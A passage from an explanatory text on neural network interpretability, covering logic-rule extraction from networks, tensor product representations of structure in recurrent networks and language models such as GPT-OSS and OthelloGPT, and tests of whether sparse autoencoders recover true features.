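The rules disagree with the network on 28% to 38% of images, so they predict its answers only roughly. A person could read nine or ten predicates for one image but would struggle to read 567 for one class.

To ground a predicate, the program covers part of an image with random noise and looks for a small region whose removal switches the predicate off. It also checks that the region on its own, surrounded by noise, switches the predicate on. These tests give stronger evidence than finding that a concept and an active neuron often occur together. Human annotators then outline the regions more exactly and look for a concept the regions share. The resulting names don't correspond one to one with predicates. One ResNet predicate responds to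 bird beaks in several species, while another responds to both fox ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. A predicate for squirrel tails switched off when the researchers moved the tail to another part of the picture.

The predicates can also help explain mistakes. When Geng and colleagues altered a photograph of a jay to fool the network, a predicate associated with trays became true, and the network changed its answer to "tray". They repeated this kind of attack on 1,000 images for each network. Newly active predicates were the main cause of 623 errors in ResNet, while the loss of the correct class's predicates was the main cause of 653 errors in ViT.

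### Agreeing with a network and explaining it

High fidelity means that a rule gives the same answers as the network on the tested inputs, but the network may reach them in a different way. If the unit from the earlier example is tested only on inputs where c is false, the rule "a AND b" has a fidelity of 100%. But it leaves out c, which has the largest weight, and gives the wrong answer when all three inputs are true. The correct rule came from the weights, so it also holds for untested inputs.

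The rules that NEUROLOGIC extracts fall between these two cases. Their predicates are real neurons, and masking words provides some evidence of what activates them. But the program finds the connections between predicates and classes by fitting examples, not from the weights of the later layers. A rule for the last layer also leaves out how the earlier layers computed its predicates. By the last layer, the model has already mostly separated the four emotions, which helps explain why short rules do so well there. Testing whether the answer depends on a predicate requires an intervention.

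### Training networks to produce rules

Researchers can connect the rule more closely to the computation by designing the network with rules in mind. *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) does this for networks that take named concepts as input. For each class, the first layer adds up the sizes of the weights leaving each concept, then converts the totals into relative importances. If the totals are 4 for water, 4 for sand and 1 for sky, the importances at the standard setting are 1, 1 and 0.05. The layer multiplies each concept's value by its importance, so sky has very little effect.

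Training also penalises the *entropy* of the importances, which is highest when every concept matters equally. This pushes the network to rely on a few concepts. Afterwards, a program drops concepts with an importance below 0.5, rounds the values of the remaining concepts to 0 or 1, and records each combination with the network's answer. It turns each combination that leads to a class into a clause, then joins the clauses with OR, starting with the most common and adding others as long as they make the rule more accurate on separate examples.

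The rule is an approximation, because the network uses the unrounded values and receives weak input from the concepts that the rule leaves out. The pairs (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (0, 1) in the table, but the network can treat them differently. The rules' fidelity to the network was 79.1% for predicting whether intensive-care patients would recover, 90.9% for identifying electoral democracies and 99.9% for bird species. The networks lost little accuracy from this design, reaching 93.0% on bird species, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary neural network and 81.6% for a decision tree.

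The Deep Concept Reasoner, which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, produces a separate rule for every input. Each concept has a truth value and a vector, as in a concept embedding model. One small network uses the vector to determine whether the concept belongs in the rule, and another determines whether to put NOT in front of it. The model then applies the rule to the truth values alone.

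In the paper's example, the rule for a banana is "yellow AND NOT round", and softness is irrelevant. The model computes NOT by subtracting from 1 and AND by taking the smallest value. If "yellow" is 0.9 and "round" is 0.2, then "NOT round" is 0.8, and the score for "banana" is 0.8, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8.

Barbiero and colleagues tested the model on adding two handwritten digits, using only the sums as labels. It was right 97.4% of the time, while four systems that had the rules of addition built in scored 97.2% to 98.0%. The rules it learned were also sensible. For example, they require a 9 and an 8, in either order, for a sum of 17.

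The rule does determine the answer here, but the networks that choose the rule use vectors nobody can read. In principle, they could recognise a banana from the vectors and then pick any true statement about it, such as "yellow" for one photograph and "soft" for another. The reader could check the calculation without learning why the model chose that rule. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the single rule they build for a class by combining individual rules may not match the model's exact reasoning.

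The text models of Lee and colleagues leave less room for this. Their network also chooses a rule for each input, but its answer then depends on how well the rule works across the training data:

confidence in answer y = (n_y + β) ÷ (n + Kβ)

Here n is the number of training examples that satisfy the rule, n_y is the number of those with answer y, K is the number of possible answers, and β is a constant that the model learns. Suppose there are two possible answers and β is 1. If 180 of the 200 reviews that contain "awesome" at least twice are positive, the confidence is 181/202, or about 0.90. If only two reviews satisfy a rule and both are positive, the confidence is lower, at 3/4, because the rule has so few examples. There are too many possible rules to count examples for each, so another network estimates the numbers.

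This prevents the model from justifying an answer with a pattern that has no general connection to that answer. But if a review contains "awesome" twice and "boring" once, the model still has to choose between the two rules, and the explanation doesn't include the reason for that choice.

### Learnable logic gates

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda et al., 2025) adds a layer of logic gates to a concept bottleneck, between the concepts and the final weighted sum. Each gate takes two concepts and can learn any of the 16 possible yes-or-no operations on them, including AND, OR and XOR.

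Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, so the output of each operation has to change gradually with its inputs. An ordinary gate jumps from 0 to 1. Vemuri and colleagues therefore use formulas that also accept values in between:

- a AND b = ab
- a OR b = a + b − ab
- a XOR b = a + b − 2ab
- NOT a = 1 − a

When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, these versions of AND, OR and XOR give the same results as ordinary logic gates. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, AND gives 0.18, OR gives 0.92 and XOR gives 0.74.

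The choice of operation has to be gradual too. Each gate has a weight for each of the 16 operations, and the weights add up to 1. The gate computes all 16 results, multiplies each by its weight and outputs the largest. Training can then shift weight from one operation to another. Once a single operation has all the weight, the gate is fixed, and a reader can replace it with that operation's name.

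Naming a gate after its largest weight can be misleading if the weights remain split. Suppose AND has a weight of 0.6 and XOR has 0.4. The gate outputs 0.6 when both concepts are present and 0.4 when only one is, so it behaves more like OR than AND.

The gates improved accuracy on three image collections:

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) | Objects (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
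| Bottleneck with hard concepts | 63.6% | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Bottleneck with an extra ordinary layer | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Logic gates, 16 operations | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |
| Logic gates, 8 simpler operations | 63.3% | 86.4% | 59.5% |

On a fourth collection, with more than 500 kinds of scene, the gates only matched the plain bottleneck, at about 85%.

Pairing concepts at random worked as well as learning which ones to pair, so the gain in accuracy is not strong evidence that the model has found the right rules. The final layer is still a weighted sum, so the explanation for a bird species can involve up to 250 gates, each with its own weight. Stacking gates into longer formulas made the results worse, with accuracy on birds falling from 81.6% with one layer to 77.6% with two and 58.8% with three.

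The concepts may not be reliable either. The best bird model gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01, and raising it to 1 cut accuracy to 41.9%. The plain bottleneck used the same low weight, so this doesn't explain the difference between the two models. But with so low a weight, neither model is penalized much when its concept values differ from their labels, so leakage is possible in both.

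The method gave clearer rules on artificial images of simple shapes, where the gates produced the answers without a weighted sum. For three classes with known definitions, such as "NOT (c₁ XOR c₂) AND c₃", the gates learned exactly the right rule.

### Probabilistic AND and OR

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) also uses no final weighted sum. Its network has a layer of AND nodes, each a possible rule, followed by OR nodes that combine the rules for each class. The inputs are columns of a table, such as a patient's test results, so people can already read them.

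An AND node gives each input a weight between −1 and 1. A weight of 1 means that the input must be true, −1 that it must be false, and 0 that it doesn't matter. Values in between express how likely it is that the condition belongs in the rule. If an input is true with probability p, its factor is

- 1 − w(1 − p) for a positive weight w
- 1 − |w|p for a negative weight w

The node multiplies the factors. For "a AND b AND NOT c", the weights are 1, 1 and −1. If the inputs have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. If b had a weight of 0.5, its factor would be 0.9 instead of 0.8, so a low value of b would reduce the result less.

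An OR node computes the probability that at least one of its rules holds. For example, two rules with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The nodes can also allow for missing information. If a table records which objects are balls but not their colour, for example, a rule for green balls can multiply its result by the share of balls that are green.

After training, a program replaces the weights one at a time, starting with the output layer and taking the largest weights first. It compares the network's error when the weight is 0 with the error when it is 1, or −1 if the weight was negative, and keeps the value with the lower error. Weights of 0.80, −0.65 and 0.15 for "ball", "green" and "heavy" might become 1, −1 and 0, which gives the rule "ball AND NOT green". The program then removes any conditions that don't reduce the error.

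If the inputs are yes-or-no values and no information is missing, the fixed network gives the same results as ordinary logic. The rules are judged by their accuracy and readability, not their fidelity, because there is no separate network for them to match. Perreault and colleagues compared their network with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), a similar network that ends in a weighted sum. F1 measures how well each classifies new examples.

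| Task | Neural Logic Network: F1 | Rules | RRL: F1 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe: has X won? | 100% | 8.0 | 100% | 313.6 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 98.1% | 6.8 | 98.9% | 35.0 |
| Monk's second problem (a logic puzzle) | 79.2% | 18.6 | 95.3% | 101.0 |
| Adult income | 65.4% | 69.2 | 80.3% | 2,855.2 |
| Balance scale | 57.5% | 94.2 | 73.9% | 691.6 |

In tic-tac-toe, the eight rules are X's eight winning lines. On the last three tasks, the network with fewer rules was much less accurate. The balance scale is especially hard because the answer depends on whether weight times distance is larger on the left or the right. A formula made of AND, OR and NOT has to list all 625 cases, much like the formula for "at least 10 of 20".

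Even when a rule is exactly what the model computes, it may not be the rule a person would expect. In an early test on tic-tac-toe, one network learned the correct rules for rows and columns, but for each diagonal it learned that X wins if the diagonal contains no O. This was right on every finished game in the data, but under this rule an empty board would also count as a win for X.

Readable rules can also perform worse on new kinds of input. Perreault and colleagues trained a neural network to detect attacks on computer networks. Its 24 rules had an F1 score of 99.7% on the training data, but only 81.4% on test data with 16 additional types of attack.

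### Rule length and fidelity

For a given set of atoms, adding clauses usually lets a rule match more of the network's answers, but each new clause tends to add less. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs "beach". Sixty of them share one combination of atoms, 25 share another, ten share a third, and the last five each have a combination of their own. One clause then covers 60% of the photographs and three cover 95%, but the last 5% needs five more. In their work on entropy-based explanations, Barbiero and colleagues suggest that people without special training can handle a rule of about nine terms. A short rule will therefore often leave out rare cases, and a reader who cares about them needs to know which are missing.

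Longer rules are not always more faithful across different methods or networks. On the telescope data, ECLAIRE used 65 times as many clauses as NEUROLOGIC but agreed with the network less often. VisionLogic used more predicates per image for Swin-T than for any other network, but agreed with ConvNet-Base more often than with Swin-T.

The length of a rule also depends on its atoms. The clauses for DistilBERT are short because each predicate is a neuron that summarises most of the model's computation. People can read these clauses only in their grounded version, which replaces the neurons with words and their positions. The grounded version detected sadness with an F1 score of only 0.499, though this was better than the 0.297 of EmoLex, a dictionary of emotional words. The low score suggests that the words capture only part of what the neurons respond to. A fuller description of those neurons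 could be much longer than the rule that contains them.

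## Can the atoms be combined into ordered structures such as sentences and lists?

A list of atoms leaves out their arrangement, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same list. Adding up one direction per word also gives both sentences the same point in representation space. A language model can tell the sentences apart, so its representations must record who bites whom. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) asked whether representations have structure beyond a "bag of features", since most computer programs use data structures far more complex than sets.

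A network could represent a word in a position by combining one reusable vector for the word with another for the position. With 10,000 words and 50 positions, it would need 10,050 vectors. If it had a separate atom for every word in every position, such as "dog as subject" and "dog as object", it would need 500,000 atoms, and learning "dog as subject" would not help it learn "dog as object".

### Binding words to positions

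In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to represent ordered structures, called *tensor product representations*, and he published a longer account in 1990. The method pairs each element of a structure, called a *filler*, with its position, called a *role*. It binds the two by taking their *outer product*, which multiplies every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of the role to give a matrix. The sum of these matrices represents the whole structure.

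Suppose the fillers are dog = (2, 1) and man = (1, 3), and the roles are subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). We leave out the verb to keep the example small.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| dog as subject | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| man as object | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Sum: dog bites man** | 3, 1 | 4, 3 |
| man as subject | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| dog as object | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Sum: man bites dog** | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |

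Adding the fillers alone gives (3, 4) for both sentences, but the two matrices differ.

*Unbinding* recovers a filler from the sum by using a vector that picks out one role. For the subject, this vector is (1, −1). Multiplying its coordinates by those of the subject role and adding the results gives 1, while doing the same with the object role gives 0. Doing this with each row of the "dog bites man" matrix gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which is the vector for "dog". The other matrix gives 3 − 2 = 1 and 4 − 1 = 3, which is the vector for "man". The first result can be read as a logical atom, "the subject is 'dog'", which is true of the first sentence and false of the second.

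Unbinding is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Only two role vectors with two coordinates can meet this condition, so including the verb would require a third coordinate. With more roles than coordinates, unbinding is no longer exact, but it can still be accurate.

### Substituting the structure for the network's own representations

A network's representation is a list of numbers, and it may hold such a structure in stretched or rotated form. Researchers therefore compare it with

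W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f and r are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the outer product, W is a matrix that reshapes the sum, and b is a constant vector.

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with a new method, now known as DISCOVER. The researchers used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. An encoder converted a sequence of up to six digits into a single representation, and a decoder produced the output from that representation alone. The researchers guessed which roles the encoder used, then fitted the vectors, W and b so that the formula came as close as possible to the encoder's representations. They then replaced the encoder with the formula, left the decoder unchanged, and counted how often the whole output was correct.

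The table gives the accuracy after this substitution for different guesses about the roles. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends of the sequence.

| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | Neighbouring digits | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 0% |
| Reverse | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| Interleave | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 0% |
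| Sort | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% |

Even a sensible way to describe a list can fail the test. Counting from the left, for example, almost never works for the reversing network. For sorting, the original order of the digits doesn't matter, and the formula works almost as well without positions. In another experiment, no set of roles fitted networks that read the digits in both directions. These networks themselves copied only 83% of sequences correctly, so they may not have learned a reliable way to store order.

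McCoy and colleagues found much less structure in four standard sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one representation for use in other tasks. They trained classifiers on the original representations and checked how often the classifiers gave the same answers for the formula's versions. Averaged over tests of sentiment, paraphrase and similarity, the answers matched 58% to 81% of the time with a formula that left out positions, and adding positions raised this by at most two percentage points. Positions mattered more for natural language inference, where using positions in a tree raised agreement from 49% to 67% for one encoder and from 58% to 76% for another. The researchers suggest that the encoders' training tasks, like the sorting task, may not have required them to store much information about word order.

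In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) used a program to learn the roles. They studied a recurrent network that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into actions (two left turns and a jump) with 98.5% accuracy. With six sets of roles chosen by hand, accuracy after substitution was between 4% and 44%. With their program, which could assign each word a blend of up to 50 learned roles, it was 94.8%. When they replaced each blend with its strongest role, accuracy fell to 81.7%, so the roles were not entirely separate categories. They also used the learned structure to edit the network's representations, and its output changed as predicted. Like the earlier study, theirs found no robust structure in sentence encoders.

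### From letter lists to large language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the test to more kinds of network. They began with four designs, including Transformers, the design behind most current language models. Each network copied, reversed or interleaved a list of up to six letters. When roles were based on a letter's position counted from both ends of the list, average accuracy after substitution was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task, and 97.3% for the other. A scheme based on neighbouring letters always did worse, even though it had 729 roles rather than 21, so the number of roles does not explain the success.

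A large language model computes a representation for every token at every layer, so it has no single representation of a sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore used the representation of the final period, where information about the whole sentence could collect. They trained separate decoders to reconstruct the text from the period in seven open models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders always reconstructed the text correctly, from both the models' own representations and the formula's.

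For more complex sentences, roles based on a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence worked better than roles based on grammar. At the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, the decoders reconstructed 96% of sentences from the formula, compared with 71% from the model's real representations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has this structure in a noisy form, which the formula cleans up. However, the formula is built from the words and their positions, so it can restore details that the model's representation has lost. High accuracy after substitution therefore doesn't show that everything in the formula is in the model.

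These decoders were new networks, so their success does not show that the language models use the structure. To test whether they do, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They replaced the model's representations of the input at every layer, except those of text that was the same in every prompt, and had the model answer from the replacements.

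In the best formula, each token's representation contains that token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the representation at "poet" would include "spy" with a role meaning "subject noun, as stored at the object noun". With roles of this kind designed for each task, the model stayed almost as accurate as before. The largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. GPT-OSS correctly answered 76% of the syllogisms and at least 94% of the problems in the other tasks.

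### Moving a word by editing the representation

If the structure is a sum of pairs, subtracting one pair and adding another should change only that part. For example, subtracting "dog as subject" from the representation of "dog bites man" and adding "cat as subject" should give "cat bites man". McCoy and colleagues made 31 types of edit to GPT-OSS, usually changing the representations of several tokens at every layer. On average, 90.3% of the edits produced the intended answer.

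Some edits replaced a filler. Given "−2 + 3 * −4", the model answers −14, and changing the 3 to an 8 should give −34. These edits worked 97.8% of the time. Others kept the filler but changed its role. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers moved "polite" so that the model would respond as if the economists were polite. In the present-tense task, these edits worked 98.0% of the time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases.

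Editing only the token in question worked almost as well for replacing a filler but much less well for changing a role. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at that word, while its place in the structure is spread over later tokens too.

These edits might only be moving words between numbered positions, regardless of grammar. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences in which an adjective moves between the same two positions but changes grammatical role in different ways. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from a phrase describing the subject into the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes it from the object into a phrase describing the object. If only position mattered, an edit made for one sentence would also work on the other.

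Edits made for the right sentence worked 94% to 100% of the time. Edits made for the other sentence worked at most 7% of the time with prepositional phrases, but up to 61% of the time with relative clauses. The edits therefore depend on grammatical structure, though word order explains part of their effect for some sentences.

### Word and position pairs left out of the fit

The results so far do not rule out a network that has a separate direction for every pair, because the formula can also fit such a network if its vectors are large enough. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, out of the data used to fit the formula. These pairs were in the networks' training data, but the formula had to predict their representations from C in other places and other letters in third place. Accurate predictions are possible only if the network combines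 letters and places consistently.

The first test of this used two artificial networks with known structures. One combined fillers and roles by outer product, and the other assigned an unrelated random vector to every pair. The formula fitted both networks well on familiar pairs but could predict new pairs only for the first, so a good fit on familiar pairs is weak evidence that a network uses reusable parts.

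For almost all the trained networks, the formula did well on new pairs compared with guessing. If three letters appear in places that are new for them, someone who knows which letters and places are left can arrange them in six ways, so a guess is right one time in six. The formula did not clearly beat guessing for the Transformer that interleaved letters or for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. For the period representations, the result also depended on a penalty that kept the filler and role vectors small. In preliminary tests on three language models with five new pairs per example, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it.

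Consistent representations don't guarantee that a network can handle combinations that weren't in its training data. McCoy and colleagues cite work in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when the word was an object. They suggest that a network may develop the structure only for combinations that appeared in training.

### Squares and colours in Othello

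Board games have an obvious structure of fillers and roles. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a small Transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of the game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the board. Earlier researchers had found that *linear probes*, classifiers that use weighted sums of a representation's coordinates, could read the board from the model's representations. The probes need 192 directions, one each for "mine", "the opponent's" and "empty" on each of the 64 squares.

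Lee and colleagues replaced these separate directions with one vector per square, one per colour (counting "empty" as a colour), and a *binding matrix* B that their probe computes from the representation. The score for a colour on a square is

score = r · B · f

where r is the square's vector and f is the colour's. As in the sentence example, multiplying the matrix by a role vector extracts information about what fills that role, and the probe then compares the result with each of the three colours.

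If each square's vector has 64 coordinates, this probe can simply rearrange the 192 original directions, so we learn nothing new from its success. With 52 coordinates, the probe can't do this, but it still had 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. A standard method of compressing the original probes to the same size reached only 85% accuracy, so the squares and colours give a better summary than compression alone.

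The square vectors also partly reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were next to it on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% when Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random codes for real board positions.

Changing a square's colour in the representation made OthelloGPT predict almost exactly the legal moves for the altered board. But edits with the original probes worked about as well, so the result doesn't favour the structured version. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT stores squares and colours separately or computes outer products.

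### One structure behind several interpretability methods

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that tensor products explain why several other methods work. Differences between representations are one example. Changing the second digit of (2, 1, 7) from 1 to 5 should have the same effect as making that change in (3, 1, 0), because all the other pairs cancel out:

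(2, 1, 7) − (3, 1, 0) + (3, 5, 0) = (2, 5, 7)

Here each list of digits stands for its representation. A linear probe that reads the subject of a sentence does the same job as unbinding. A dictionary atom in a sparse autoencoder can represent one pair, such as "actor as subject". In activation patching, a researcher copies a representation from one input into the computation for another. If the two inputs are sentences that differ only in their subject, this amounts to swapping one pair.

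Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to recurrent networks and to six language and embedding models, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". They then used the fit to build probes, autoencoders and patches. The probes were mostly as accurate as ones trained in the usual way. In three language models, the effects of the constructed patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at 0.9998 or higher. The constructed autoencoders had one dictionary atom per pair. Such an atom was more active on a sentence with its pair than on one without it 95% to nearly 100% of the time, compared with 73% to 98% for ordinary autoencoders. However, the ordinary autoencoders had to learn the pairs without labels, and others trained with the pairs as labels scored 97% to nearly 100%.

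These numbers are less conclusive evidence for the unification than they seem, because a network with an unrelated direction for every pair would produce the same cancellations, dictionary atoms and patches. The probes are somewhat better evidence for shared parts, since they use the same word vectors for subjects and objects. Zhang and McCoy also report, from an experiment they call exploratory, that their fit extends to pairs left out of the fitting.

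### Who chooses the roles?

In all three 2026 studies, the researchers chose the roles, so they could be imposing their own grammar on a network that organises its information differently. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their probe works only if researchers know which structure to look for.

The substitution test rules out many reasonable choices of roles, but it cannot identify the ones the network uses, because a more detailed set passes whenever a simpler one does. If a network counts only from the left, for example, roles that count from both ends will also fit it perfectly. McCoy and colleagues accept this limit, since they set out to test whether networks have some structure of this kind, and they leave removing the unnecessary parts of the formula to later work.

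The concern is greater for GPT-OSS because the task-specific roles contain a lot of the researchers' knowledge. In arithmetic, a number's role includes the operators before it, which affect the order of the calculation. The Python task has 3,771 such roles, compared with 1,329 for a scheme based only on position. More roles are not always better, though, since the task-specific scheme did better on syllogisms with fewer roles. In the three language tasks, it was only slightly more accurate than the positional one, so the main evidence for grammatical roles there comes from the edits that moved adjectives.

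Learned roles answer the objection more directly. In the experiment by Soulos and colleagues, learned roles worked where every hand-made set of roles had failed. But another recurrent network assigned those roles, and that network is no easier to interpret than the one under study. A person would still have to work out what each learned role means, much as they would for the unnamed directions of a sparse autoencoder.

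The 2026 studies also used inputs whose structure is easy to specify, such as lists, short programs, sentences from templates and a board game. A simple program could solve every task that McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS. Ordinary text also contains idioms, vague references and hints that depend on context, and nobody has yet listed the fillers and roles that would cover them.

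## Do the methods find the right atoms when the answer is known?

McCoy and colleagues used two artificial networks with known designs to distinguish reusable structure from a good fit. Researchers can test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) similarly. They choose a set of atoms, add a few together to make each artificial representation, train an SAE on these representations without giving it the atoms, and count how many atoms it recovers.

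### Explained variance and recovery

These tests measure two things. *Explained variance* measures how well the SAE rebuilds the representations:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared distance from x to x̂) ÷ (mean squared distance from x to the average x)

It is 1 if every rebuilt representation x̂ equals the original x, and 0 if the SAE does no better than always returning the average.

*Recovery* measures whether a method has learned the true atoms. For each true atom, researchers find the learned atom with the highest cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They commonly count the true atom as recovered if this similarity exceeds 0.8.

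An SAE can score perfectly on explained variance and recover none of the true atoms. Suppose the true atoms are water, (1, 0), and sand, (0, 1), but the SAE learns (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild water as 0.71 times the first atom plus 0.71 times the second, and sand as 0.71 times the first plus 0.71 times the third. It can rebuild a photograph of a beach with both water and sand as 1.41 times the first atom. The SAE reconstructs every photograph correctly, but none of its atoms has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with water or sand.

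The wrong dictionary may be sparser than the true one. It uses two atoms for water or sand alone and one for a beach, while the true dictionary uses one for water or sand alone and two for a beach. If more than half of the photographs are beaches, the wrong dictionary needs fewer atoms on average. An SAE's training rewards only accurate rebuilding and sparsity, so the SAE can learn the wrong dictionary, much as a network trained only on answers can learn the wrong concepts.

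### A test with 3,200 known atoms

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They built each artificial representation by adding about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They gave every SAE the correct number of atoms and average number of active atoms, both of which researchers working on a real model would have to guess.

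When all 3,200 atoms were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered only 3, although their explained variance was about 0.67. Matryoshka, a nested design in which the first few atoms must rebuild the representation by themselves, also recovered almost none.

In the second version of the test, atoms occurred at uneven frequencies, as they do in real models. The most common occurred in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. TopK now recovered 43% of the atoms, and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%. All the designs explained about 71% of the variance.

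Almost all the recovered atoms were among the most frequent, as theory predicted. Under the frequencies used in the test, the most common 9% of atoms account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. A dictionary that recovers only these common atoms would describe much of what happens in a typical sample, but it would be little help in finding a rare feature.

The test is hard by the standard Hu and colleagues used for their dictionary atoms. With 20 atoms active at once, their criterion requires every overlap to be below 1/39, or about 0.026. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so theorems of this kind don't guarantee recovery here. But TopK's 99.9% shows that the equal-frequency data contained enough information to find the atoms, so the other designs failed because of how they learn.

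On a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, TopK had no clear advantage over dictionaries with random parts. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success on the artificial data to the simple set-up.

### Dictionaries with random parts

To test SAEs on real models without knowing the true atoms, Korznikov and colleagues compared them with three baselines that cannot learn freely:

- A *frozen decoder* keeps its atoms at random directions. Only the encoder, which determines when each atom is active and how strongly, can learn.
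- A *frozen encoder* responds to random directions in the input. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* lets each atom move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.

If an SAE's scores depend on finding the right atoms, these baselines should do much worse. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 atoms and about 160 active at a time.

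| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

*Probing* measures how accurately a classifier can recognise a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the single atom that best separates examples of the concept from other examples. Guessing scores 0.5. *Editing* tests whether changing atoms can alter one fact without altering others. For example, the researchers replace some of the atom strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

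The soft-frozen SAE's atoms were also about as easy to describe as the trained SAE's. In a detection test, which checks whether a description predicts the passages that activate an atom, accuracy averaged 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, roughly 30% of the atoms scored above 0.7. The baselines' atoms had descriptions that would fit in a list of discoveries, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

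### How close the baselines come

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* overstates its result when it describes the baselines as matching trained SAEs. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The frozen decoder explains much less of the variance than the trained SAE. Its directions also aren't entirely arbitrary, because the researchers drew them to match the overall spread of the real representations.

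The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any atom can reach a given direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but an atom can be useful without an exact match. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, at which the probing score fell only to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681. That limit still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a learned direction, about 15 times the typical overlap of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

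Some of the close editing results also don't count as evidence against the trained SAEs' atoms, because those SAEs barely beat an edit that does nothing. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At the later Gemma layer and in Llama, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One Llama baseline scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and its probing was at chance.

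The main conclusion still holds despite these objections. An SAE can get good scores for description, probing and editing with atoms that stay close to random directions, so these scores don't show that its atoms are the ones the model uses. The scores also don't show that trained atoms are meaningless, since a trained SAE and a constrained one may both capture part of the same structure. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines with any new design and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

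Another baseline randomises the language model instead of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models with random weights, and the atoms were about as interpretable as those from trained models. A later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), reports similar description and reconstruction scores for trained and random models in many settings, across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights. A readable atom may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned.

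### Correlated and nested features

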